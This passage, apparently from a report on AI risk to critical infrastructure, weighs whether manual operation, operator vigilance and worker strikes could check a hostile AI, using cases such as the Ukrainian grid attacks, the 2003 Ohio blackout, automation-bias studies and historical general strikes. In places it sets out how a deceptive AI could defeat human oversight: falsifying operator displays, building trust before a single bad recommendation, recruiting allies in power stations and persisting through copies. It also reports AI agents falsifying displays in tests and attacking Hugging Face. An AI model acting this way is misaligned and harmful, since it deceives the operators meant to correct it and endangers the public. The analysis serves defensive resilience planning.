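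E-ISAC and SANS rated the attack's effect on Ukraine's power supply as low because only a small share of the country's customers lost power, and only for a short time. The episode is strong evidence that crews can undo remote switching when the equipment is intact. It is much weaker evidence that they could restore power after a national blackout, when there might be no live grid nearby to reconnect to.

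Attackers struck again on 17 December 2016, this time at a large transmission substation outside Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of the power it was using that night. Engineers switched to manual operation and restored the supply a little over an hour later. CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017) now includes a US government statement attributing the attack to Russian state actors.

The second attack was shorter but more worrying. The security analyst Joe Slowik argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, so that engineers hurrying to restore power by hand might damage the unprotected equipment. That part of the attack didn't work. If Slowik is right, the attackers had learned from the 2015 attack that crews would restore power by hand, and planned to make that response cause damage. An AI system that had read about the first attack could draw the same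 lesson.

### Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline

Criminals seeking money caused the other two well-known cases of manual operation. In one, on 19 March 2019, attackers encrypted files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees and about 170 sites. Hydro refused to pay a ransom and disconnected its plants from one another to stop the damage spreading.

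Hydro's smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. This was important because molten aluminium can set solid in the cells if a smelter loses power for several hours. The factories that press aluminium into window frames and car parts had a harder time. Their machines still worked, but staff couldn't look up what customers had ordered, so they used paper copies, and some retired workers who remembered the old methods came back to help. Two days after the attack, these factories were producing about half their normal output. The attack cost Hydro about $70 million, and recovery took weeks.

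Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 criminals encrypted some of its office computers, and the company shut down the whole pipeline to keep the attack from reaching the controls. Before restarting the pipeline five days later, the company ran one section under manual control for a limited period, using fuel already in storage, and sent more than 50 people to walk and drive along the pipeline looking for problems. It also paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

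Colonial's pumps and pipe were undamaged, but a fuel pipeline carries batches of different fuels for different owners, and a company that can't keep track of them may have to stop even if every valve still works. In 2022 the US pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, saying that Colonial had failed to prepare properly for shutting down and restarting by hand. The shutdown is weak evidence that pipelines can't run manually. It better supports the conclusion that a company can own the necessary valves and have no workable plan for using them.

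### Poland's wind farms and the Iberian restart

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a factory, and a power station that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Local grid operators lost their remote connection to the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating power because their own controllers still worked. At the power station, security software blocked the hackers' attempt to erase its computers. Some of the damaged controllers at the farms needed repair or replacement on site.

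Poland's experience shows the value of equipment that keeps running safely when it loses contact with the control room. Because the farms' equipment did this, crews didn't have to rush from site to site in midwinter. The attack might have been much worse if the grid had needed the farms to cut their output quickly, since nobody could have ordered that remotely.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was an accident. Voltage rose out of control, protection systems disconnected power stations, and at 12:33 the mainland grids of both countries collapsed. Restarting a grid is much harder than closing breakers on one that is still live, because most power stations need electricity from outside to start.

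A few stations, mostly hydroelectric, can start with only batteries or a diesel generator. Operators use such a station to energise a power line, connect a small group of customers and wait for the frequency to settle before connecting more. A common rule of thumb limits each step to about 5 per cent of the generating capacity already running. A 200-megawatt station could therefore take on 10 megawatts at a time and reach 180 megawatts in 18 steps, which would take an hour and a half at five minutes a step. Operators then match the frequencies of neighbouring live sections of the grid and join them.

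France and Morocco, whose grids were still running, began sending power to Spain within about half an hour of the collapse. Portugal's own starting stations got going only late in the afternoon, after earlier attempts had failed. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid shortly after midnight, and Spain at about four in the morning. Spain's main business association estimated the economic loss at about €1.6 billion. Several people died, some from home generator fumes.

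Operators did most of this work from control rooms that still had backup power and software they could trust. The restart is therefore evidence of how long the job takes with working computers, not that people could revive a national grid by hand. Crews without those computers would probably need much longer.

| Case | What people lost | What they did by hand | People involved | How long it lasted | Cost |
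|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power for 225,000 customers, and central control | Closed breakers at substations | Field crews, number unclear | 3 to 6 hours without power, over 2 months of constrained operation | Unclear |
| Ukraine, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's supply that night | Restored power at one large substation | Substation engineers, number unclear | Just over an hour | Unclear |
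| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Office computers and order records | Ran plants with local controls and paper | Staff across a company of 35,000, plus some retirees | Weeks | About $70 million |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Office computers, then all normal deliveries | Ran one section and patrolled the pipeline | More than 50 on patrol | 5 days | $4.4 million ransom, half recovered, plus lost business |
| Poland, 2025 | Remote control of more than 30 wind and solar farms | Repaired controllers on site | Unclear | No interruption to generation | Unclear |
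| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Nearly all mainland power | Some work at power stations and substations, mostly under control-room direction | Unclear | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | About €1.6 billion in Spain, and several deaths |

### What these recoveries had in their favour

People managed to restore service in every case, sometimes very quickly. The attackers in Ukraine had spent months inside the companies' networks, but once a crew had switched a substation to manual, the attackers could no longer open its breakers remotely. This is probably the best argument that manual operation would check an AI, because even a model that can act a thousand times faster than a person gains nothing from its speed if the breaker no longer responds to network commands.

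But the people who restored service had advantages they might not have against a capable, hostile AI. The criminals who attacked Hydro and Colonial wanted to be paid, and had no reason to destroy a smelter or burst a pipe. The Ukrainian attackers caused a limited blackout and didn't try to stop the crews as they went from one substation to the next. Almost all the heavy equipment survived. Spain could import power from its neighbours, and Hydro could hire specialists whose own computers still worked.

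An AI attack might also be part of a longer conflict. Once the crews in Ukraine had closed the breakers, they could spend the following months rebuilding their computer systems. If copies of an AI were still trying to get back in, each repaired computer could give them another way in. The companies might have to stay in manual operation until people had dealt with the AI, and would then need the 210 people at substations rather than the 20 in vans.

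### Many sites on the same day

Manual operation got a small test in July 2026, when attackers broke into the controllers of water systems across the United States. They hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted* that CISA knew of more than 100 exposed systems that attackers had targeted that month. US officials suspected Iran, and nobody has publicly attributed the attacks to AI.

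*Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes how attackers locked operators out of their own controllers. Some systems lost pressure or flooded, and one treatment plant in Minnesota went offline for a few hours. Some utilities switched to manual operation and told residents to boil their water. As of the end of July, no contaminated water had been reported. Gus Serino, a water-security specialist quoted in the article, thought the sector's inherent resilience had helped limit the harm.

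This is encouraging evidence that people can cope with attacks in many places at once. But most American towns have their own water utility with its own operators, so responding to attacks on 30 towns may take only a few people in each. A company that runs hundreds of unstaffed sites with a small team of travelling technicians would find simultaneous attacks much harder to handle.

Suppose such a company has 200 pumping stations and 40 field workers. Each station's tank lasts 12 hours, so a worker has to visit twice every 12 hours, once to start the pump and once to stop it. Each visit takes an hour, including the drive, and each worker does one 12-hour shift a day.

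| Stations under manual operation | Hours of water in each tank | Visits a day | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 40 | 4 |
| 200 | 12 | 800 | 67 |
| 200 | 24 | 400 | 34 |

The company could easily handle an attack on ten stations. If all 200 were attacked, its 40 workers could make only 480 visits a day, enough for 120 stations, leaving 80 unattended. With tanks twice the size, the workers could cover all 200, at least until they needed time off. Storage can therefore make up for a shortage of people, which is one reason water systems are easier to run by hand than power grids.

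Companies often cope with storms by borrowing crews from their neighbours, but after an attack on a whole country, the neighbours would need their own crews. Companies would also struggle to fuel their vans if the pipelines and filling stations had stopped, and to find out where to send them if the mobile network had failed. Phone masts commonly have only a few hours of battery power. During the Iberian blackout, phone service got worse through the afternoon as the batteries ran down.

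Attacking many sites used to take many skilled people. AI could change that. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models with hacking abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's to become free to download during 2027. A rogue AI with thousands of copies would be able to attack many sites at once even more easily. Defenders can't copy themselves, and someone still has to drive to each pumping station to run it by hand.

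### When there is nothing left to switch on

Manual operation only helps if the equipment still works. According to Help Net Security, an intruder at an Israeli food producer used the plant's controls to destroy the compressors in its refrigeration system. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, and had to rework all of it because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals.

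That was one system at one site, in a country with working suppliers. A large power transformer weighs more than a hundred tonnes, and manufacturers often build it to order for one site. Delivery can take two years or more. Companies usually keep few spares, which is sensible when transformers fail one at a time.

If an attack destroyed enough transformers to cut a region's electricity supply by a fifth, the power company would have to ration the rest, perhaps by cutting off each district for a fifth of the day, or 4.8 hours. If the control room were also out of action and the company split each district's daily outage into two, workers would have to open and close the breakers by hand twice a day at each substation. For 50 substations, that would mean 200 visits a day, whereas the Ukrainian crews mostly had to switch the power back on once. If each visit took an hour, the company would need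 50 people on duty every day, working eight-hour shifts in crews of two, until the new transformers arrived.

Protective devices, especially those without software, make this sort of damage harder to cause. But some plants put part of their protection in the same controllers that run the machinery. In activity related to the July attacks, intruders disabled shutdown and alarm functions and altered what operators saw on their screens, according to CISA guidance summarised by Mondaq. After such an attack, an operator who started a pump by hand at the local panel could ruin it, because the system that should have stopped the pump would no longer work.

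Attackers have rarely managed to destroy heavy equipment so far, in large part because of the lack of engineering knowledge that Kaspersky's researchers noticed. It is hard to say how far AI has already removed that obstacle. Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen tests show that models can reach and operate industrial controls, but that is easier than working out how to wreck an unfamiliar plant.

### What to check at a site

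*FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that after the July attacks, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency urged water utilities to maintain their ability to operate manually. Managers can test this ability by turning off the local controller, under supervision and at a quiet time, and seeing whether the pump still starts when switched to "hand". This is a better test than checking that the pump has a "hand" switch, because the switch may depend on the computer it is supposed to replace.

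Engineers next need to find out which protective devices would still work. They should know which ones contain no software and which ones an intruder could reach over the network. For devices that do contain software, they need a trusted copy of the correct settings, on paper or on a computer that never goes online, to check each relay against before putting power through it. The 2016 attack on Kyiv is why they should do this before closing the breaker.

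Operators have to take manual control before stored supplies run out. A tank that lasts six hours will be empty before the pump restarts if the only person who can start it lives seven hours away. Substations have a less obvious deadline, because their relays and breakers usually run on batteries that the grid keeps charged. If those batteries last eight hours without grid power, a crew that arrives after ten hours may be unable to switch the substation on safely.

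Managers should then count the people who have operated the site by hand in the past year, since skills fade without practice. They should leave out anyone another site is also relying on. Keeping a single post staffed around the clock takes at least four or five people. They also need keys, printed diagrams and a radio that works when the phones don't.

Colonial's shutdown suggests that a site could have to stop even if its equipment still works. A waterworks might be able to pump water but not test it, because the laboratory's results go through the office network. A power station might be unable to order fuel.

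After the first Ukrainian attack, CISA advised planning for a control system that actively works against safe operation. A realistic drill would therefore start with screens that show normal readings while something is going wrong, so that staff have to compare them with the gauges on the equipment. It should also last long enough to be difficult. Ten minutes is enough to show that a pump starts, but a full day would take staff through the morning and evening demand peaks and at least one overnight shift change.

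## Whether operators notice and act in time

A crew can switch a pump to manual only after someone realises its automatic control has gone wrong. People often realise this too late, even when they are sitting at the controls and nobody is trying to deceive them.

### An afternoon without alarms

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The software was supposed to alert the operators whenever automatic protection disconnected a power line. The screens stayed on and no alarm sounded, so the operators assumed the grid was healthy.

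The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes what followed. The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over with the program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff to the server failures. The staff restarted the system and thought they had fixed it, but they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

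At 15:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and tripped, which pushed its current onto other lines. Two more tripped at 15:32 and 15:41. People at neighbouring companies had been phoning about signs of trouble, but the operators saw nothing on their own screens to explain them. They did not realise until about 15:42 that their alarms had failed. By then they could probably have averted a wider blackout only by cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that might have come too late. Nobody tried this, and another major line tripped just before 16:06. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread across the north-east.

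The operators had gone 88 minutes without knowing that they had no alarms. If they had known at once, they would have had 51 minutes before the first of those three lines tripped, and nearly two hours before the collapse. The regional coordinator, which should have spotted the danger independently, had trouble with its own analysis software for most of the afternoon.

The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the Task Force's earlier *Interim Report* (2003). It cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, about 40 times what the operators would have had to disconnect. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days. News reports linked at least 11 deaths to the blackout, and the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City.

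In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the North American grid's reliability council, attributed the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, such as the failure to keep trees away from power lines, rather than to the software. This is fair, because people had also chosen to run a control room in which the alarms could stop without anyone noticing.

### What automation leaves for people to do

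The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described much of this problem 20 years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to operators, including the rare faults that nobody foresaw. Automation also takes away the everyday work that would have prepared operators for those faults.

An experienced operator brings a chemical process smoothly to a new temperature with a few small adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. An operator who has spent years watching a computer make these adjustments may now do no better than a beginner. But operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

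Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring may have to act without that knowledge when an alarm goes off.

People are bad at monitoring. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system isn't working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank springs a leak, the controller runs the pump harder, and the level looks normal until the pump reaches full capacity.

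Bainbridge's most serious point for AI is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. She called this an impossible task when the computers followed rules that engineers had written. It is harder still with an AI model whose reasoning its own developers can't fully explain.

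The paper argues from older studies of industrial plants and aircraft, so it can't show how often operators fail. It also gives some evidence that operators want to keep their skills. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine and discount evidence that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms. People may overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it, as in Ohio, or they may act on the machine's bad advice. Most of the recent experiments measure the second form, often in doctors.

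In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM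 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

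An older experiment with 27 radiologists more closely resembles what a deceptive AI might do. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. A misaligned AI could spend much longer establishing trust, and might need people to accept only one bad recommendation.

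However, some evidence suggests that people are less prone to automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work. Many of the other participants were online workers paid by the task, who had little reason to check the advice.

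Control-room operators are experts with a strong reason to be careful, so they would probably do better than those online workers. But the Pakistani doctors and the radiologists were also experts, and they still followed bad advice. Operators who distrust the machine aren't necessarily safer, since they may dismiss a correct warning.

### How safety engineers count a person

Engineers who design chemical plants must estimate how reliable people are. In a common method called layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous fault will start and multiply that frequency by each safeguard's chance of failing. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once every ten years. An operator alerted by an alarm fails to stop it one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The tank should then overflow about once in 10,000 years.

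This multiplication is valid only if each safeguard is an independent protection layer, one that still works when the others have failed. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a paper by safety consultants, says that such a layer must be independent of the other layers and of the event that could cause an accident. It must also be fast and strong enough to prevent the accident. Somebody has to maintain it or, if it depends on a person, keep that person in practice. The company also needs evidence for the failure rate it claims, with records and regular audits.

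HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. It says the rate can be lower at sites that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Some companies don't count operators as a safeguard at all because human error is so difficult to measure. Others value operators because they can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown, an advantage that *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) emphasises.

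The alarm has to be independent too. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a post on The Petro Solutions' engineering blog, applies the one-in-ten figure only if the alarm uses no sensors, network or other hardware involved in the original fault. An operator can't respond to an overfilling tank if the broken sensor that caused the overfilling also feeds the alarm.

### Two operators and one screen

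Suppose a plant has two operators, each of whom misses one dangerous event in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same event one time in 100 (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose both operators rely on the same display, which is sometimes wrong. Each still misses one event in ten, but some of those are events that both miss because the display is wrong.

| Share of each operator's misses caused by the display | Chance that both miss the event |
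|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| One-tenth | 1.8% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| Nine-tenths | 9.0% |
| All | 10.0% |

In the last row, the second operator doesn't help, and neither would more operators, because they would all be looking at the same false reading. FirstEnergy's backup server had the same weakness, since it took over the program that had already stalled.

An attacker makes this much worse, because the table assumes that the display fails by accident, and so in only a small share of emergencies. Someone who controls the display can try to falsify it in every emergency they cause. If they succeed 95 times in 100, and the operators look at nothing else, both operators will miss at least 95 attacks in 100. The one-in-ten figure then doesn't apply, even if it is accurate for accidents.

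Falsifying the operators' display now seems plausible. An AI model found a way to do it in Booz Allen's tests, and intruders did something similar during the July 2026 water attacks. An attacker who can't falsify the display could instead trigger false alarms until the operators stop believing them. Even without an attacker, frequent nuisance alarms and sudden floods of alarms can make operators less dependable, as *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes.

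A separate source of information restores much of the protection. If one of two operators reads a mechanical gauge that the attacker can't reach, and misses the danger one time in ten, the pair will miss it at most one time in ten, whatever the screens show. Bainbridge reports a 1977 suggestion that control rooms wire their most important readings directly to the display panel and use computer screens only for detail.

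Another AI can also act as a check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors. Half of them saw an accuracy rating for each ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families, and a reminder of ChatGPT-5.1's overall accuracy. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. But three models might share a blind spot, and all three would be wrong if they relied on the same false sensor reading.

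### AI in the control room

Guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and five other countries describes where AI is entering operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC published the guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025, and the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) announced the same day that it had joined the work.

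Most of the AI near the machinery is small predictive models. Some modern local controllers use them to detect unusual behaviour or balance loads. In the control room, they can analyse SCADA data and warn of a developing fault, and at some sites AI also recommends actions to operators. Companies typically use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on their business networks, where the models may process data copied from the plant.

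A few sites have gone further, including a Japanese chemical plant where an AI directly controlled part of the plant for 35 days in early 2022. In late 2024, the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California announced a generative AI tool, but it searches technical documents and doesn't operate the reactor. The agencies' list covers types of use, not the number of sites, and predates the models of 2026, so it doesn't show how many control rooms depend on AI now. But it suggests that AI in control rooms usually advises operators, which makes automation bias a more immediate problem there than an AI that refuses to give up control.

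The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They also want operators to be able to run equipment without AI and to know what to do when its output is wrong. They advise operators to compare that output with other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. They warn that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose manual skills, and that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to more mistakes.

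This is sensible advice, and the two operators in the example needed to check against a separate sensor. The agencies also want AI systems to explain their outputs, but this is less useful against deception because the explanation comes from the system under suspicion. The guidance also can't remove Bainbridge's main difficulty, which is that operators still have to stay good at work the AI normally does for them.

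### Faults that people can't catch

Some faults leave no time for a person to act. The final collapse of the Iberian grid in 2025, for example, took only seconds. Bainbridge argues that such failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says, they shouldn't build the plant.

For slower faults, automation can give people more time. A simple program without any AI could have tested FirstEnergy's alarms every minute and sounded a separate buzzer when they stopped working, which would have reduced those 88 minutes to about one.

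AI may also help operators notice faults earlier. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. One group had on-screen procedures and alarms ranked by priority. Another had the same tools plus an AI that detected faults early and suggested what to do. In the two easier scenarios, the group with AI reacted sooner and brought the plant back to normal faster.

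In the third, more difficult scenario, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off many alarms. The operators had to keep the plant stable for 18 minutes until a field worker could repair the fault. The AI made almost no measurable difference, although a simpler measure, filtering out the less important alarms, had reduced errors in this scenario. With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the AI, but it gives little reason to expect AI to help operators much in the worst emergencies.

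The case for automation is therefore strong for fast protection and early warning, but weaker for decisions that people have minutes or hours to make, such as whether to stop trusting an AI that has started giving strange instructions. Operators facing that decision should not rely on the AI itself to raise the alarm.

### When oversight is only nominal

A company can have a person approve every decision even when that person no longer really makes them. Suppose an AI makes 500 recommendations during a 12-hour shift, and checking one properly takes three minutes. The operator has time to check at most 240. If the operator approves all 500, at least 260 won't have been properly checked, though the records will show that a person approved them. Pilots interviewed for research described in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they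 also rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation.

A low rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, because the AI may be right. Managers can test whether operators notice its mistakes by giving them some wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many they accept. Bainbridge warns against creating extra faults in the live system, since operators would stop trusting it. Managers need to repeat the test after training, because the same 2025 paper reports that people's overreliance on AI grew as they continued to use it.

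Whether operators act also depends on the rules for overriding the AI. If they can accept a recommendation with one click but have to write a report to reject it, most operators will learn to accept. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an AI can change what people pay attention to, and how confident they feel, while they keep formal authority. An operator who sees only the AI's summary of the sensor readings has much less basis for disagreeing with it.

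It is particularly worrying if managers keep hearing about problems from outsiders first. FirstEnergy's neighbours were phoning about trouble on its grid before its operators understood what was happening, and OpenAI traced its agents' attack on Hugging Face to its own tests only a week after the attack had ended. A control room can measure this by recording, for each incident, when the first evidence appeared, who noticed it and how long the operators took to act.

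## Whether workers would refuse to cooperate

Human operators can check an AI system only if they refuse harmful orders as well as notice them. Some orders take thousands of people to carry out, and a ruler can't do much if engineers, drivers and clerks all stop obeying. The case for physical human control rests partly on the hope that an AI system, or a person using one, would be just as limited without workers' cooperation.

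Strikes against those in power have had mixed results. Workers helped end a military coup in Germany in 1920 and brought down an elected government in Northern Ireland in 1974, but in Venezuela the government outlasted the strikers.

### Berlin, March 1920

On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men occupied the centre of Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, declared himself chancellor. During the night, the defence minister had asked the army's senior commanders to protect the government, but nearly all refused to fire on other soldiers. The president and several ministers fled, and the Social Democrats among them called a general strike.

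The strike began in Berlin the next day and had spread across Germany by 15 March. Up to 12 million people took part. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, no newspapers appeared, and military units in the city could communicate only by courier. Kapp's side promised new elections and threatened strikers with the death penalty, but the strike continued. The central bank also refused to pay the putschists, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive. The putschists gave up on 17 March.

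Historians disagree about how much of this the strike achieved. *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021) credits the trade unions with saving democracy. Richard Watt, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch*, attributes the putsch's failure partly to Kapp's "total incompetence". The archive also emphasises that officials in the Berlin ministries stayed loyal to the elected government. Elsewhere, many senior officials waited to see who would win, and those in the eastern provinces obeyed Kapp. A more competent chancellor might have lasted longer, but he would still have needed people to run the waterworks and pay his soldiers.

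Refusal had also helped the coup. The brigade took Berlin so easily only because the army's commanders wouldn't fight it. Some of the unions continued the strike until 22 March, after the coup had failed, to press their own demands, which weakened the democratic government, according to German History in Documents and Images.

### Ulster's power stations, 1974 and 1977

In May 1974 Northern Ireland had a new government in which Protestant unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with mainly Catholic nationalists. The Ulster Workers' Council, a small group of Protestant workers, called a strike against the government. The council particularly objected to an agreement that would have given the Irish Republic a say in running the region.

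*Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) reports that an overwhelming majority of people went to work on the morning of 15 May, when the strike began. Harry Murray, one of the organisers, thought his wife was joking when she asked why he wasn't at work.

But the council had supporters in the power stations, and by lunchtime they had cut the electricity supply to 60 per cent. The day before, a politician who opposed the government had told the assembly that the region was using about 725 megawatts and that industry took at most a third of it. The cut of about 290 megawatts was therefore bigger than industry's whole share. Factories closed and sent their workers home, which Anderson calls a lock-out rather than a strike.

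Protestant paramilitary groups kept many other people from working. They put up barricades, and in the port of Larne men with clubs made sure the shops shut. Time's *NORTHERN IRELAND* reports that more than 30 hooded men murdered two Catholic brothers who had kept their pub open. On the seventh day the leader of Britain's trade unions led a march back to work, but only about 200 people joined him.

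Electricity generation had by then fallen to about a third of normal, according to Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. Britain had 16,500 troops in Northern Ireland, but ministers learned on the fourth day that the army couldn't run the power stations on its own. *‘We couldn't do a Prague’* (2015) explains that military technicians in England needed seven days' notice because the right people were hard to assemble.

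On 27 May the army took over 21 petrol stations. In the first few hours it moved less fuel than the strikers had been letting through, according to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014). The council responded by announcing that Ballylumford, the largest power station, would close at midnight. *Time* says that a total blackout would have stopped the pumps at every water and sewage plant. The head of the government resigned the next day, two weeks after the strike began.

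Melaugh attributes the result mainly to widespread anger among Protestants, but also to support in key industries and the British government's disorganised response. Another strike three years later suggests that these factors mattered, because its organisers used much the same method and failed.

During the United Unionist Action Council strike of May 1977, workers at the Ballylumford power station, which supplied about two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity, refused to shut it down as long as other workers ignored the strike. Police recorded about 1,000 complaints of intimidation in the first three days, but the threats often made workers more determined to carry on, according to Lynn, in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*. Shipyard workers had already voted against the strike by a large majority, according to CAIN, an archive on the Northern Ireland conflict. The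 army was also ready to seize the power stations. A government assessment in the state papers nevertheless attributed the strike's failure largely to the lack of a "single, clear objective", according to Phoenix, in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*.

The 1974 strike is the best evidence that a few workers in the right place can matter more than a much larger number elsewhere. It is not very reassuring, though, because the workers used this power to bring down an elected government, with the help of armed men who stopped others from making their own choice. A misaligned AI might also look for a few allies in a power station.

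### Venezuela's oil strike

Venezuelan strikers nearly shut down the oil industry, which earned most of the country's export income, but failed to force President Hugo Chávez out of office. Business leaders and the main union federation called the national strike on 2 December 2002. Managers and technicians at PDVSA, the state oil company, joined within days, as did tanker crews, one of which anchored its ship in the main channel of Lake Maracaibo. Oil production fell from about three million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand, and drivers queued for hours to buy petrol.

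Chávez kept the loyalty of the army, which helped to retake the tankers. Many of PDVSA's production workers had never joined the strike, and the company brought in retired staff and outside contractors. The government imported petrol and dismissed about 18,000 strikers, nearly half of PDVSA's workforce. The strike gradually came to an end in early February 2003. PDVSA recovered most of its production within months, although outside estimates of output were lower than the government's.

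The government won, but the strike badly damaged the economy, which was about a quarter smaller in early 2003 than a year before. The strikers had assumed that no president could stay in office after such a loss. An AI might be even harder to outlast, because it has no voters to feed and could run on a small fraction of its chips while it waited.

| Strike | Who stopped work | What failed | How long it lasted | Result |
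|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Up to 12 million workers, with many Berlin officials refusing orders | Gas, water, electricity and newspapers in Berlin | 4 days from the coup to its collapse | The coup failed |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Power-station workers, then many others, often under threat | Two-thirds of electricity generation, and much of the fuel supply | 2 weeks | The government fell |
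| Northern Ireland, 1977 | Some workers, but not those at Ballylumford | Some services, with widespread disruption in places | Less than 2 weeks | The strike failed |
| Venezuela, 2002–2003 | Oil managers, technicians and tanker crews, and many private businesses | Most oil production and exports | 2 months | The government survived |

### What made refusal work

In the successful strikes, people knew whom or what they were opposing. Germans could read Kapp's name on his proclamations, and Protestants in 1974 could blame a single agreement. The organisers of the 1977 strike had several demands, and they couldn't unite even their own side.

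The strikers could also talk to one another. Germany's unions could reach millions of members in a day or two. Murray had far less to work with. Anderson describes him walking four miles through Belfast's harbour estate to find oil workers who might help. He stopped two men he came across and got them to come to a meeting.

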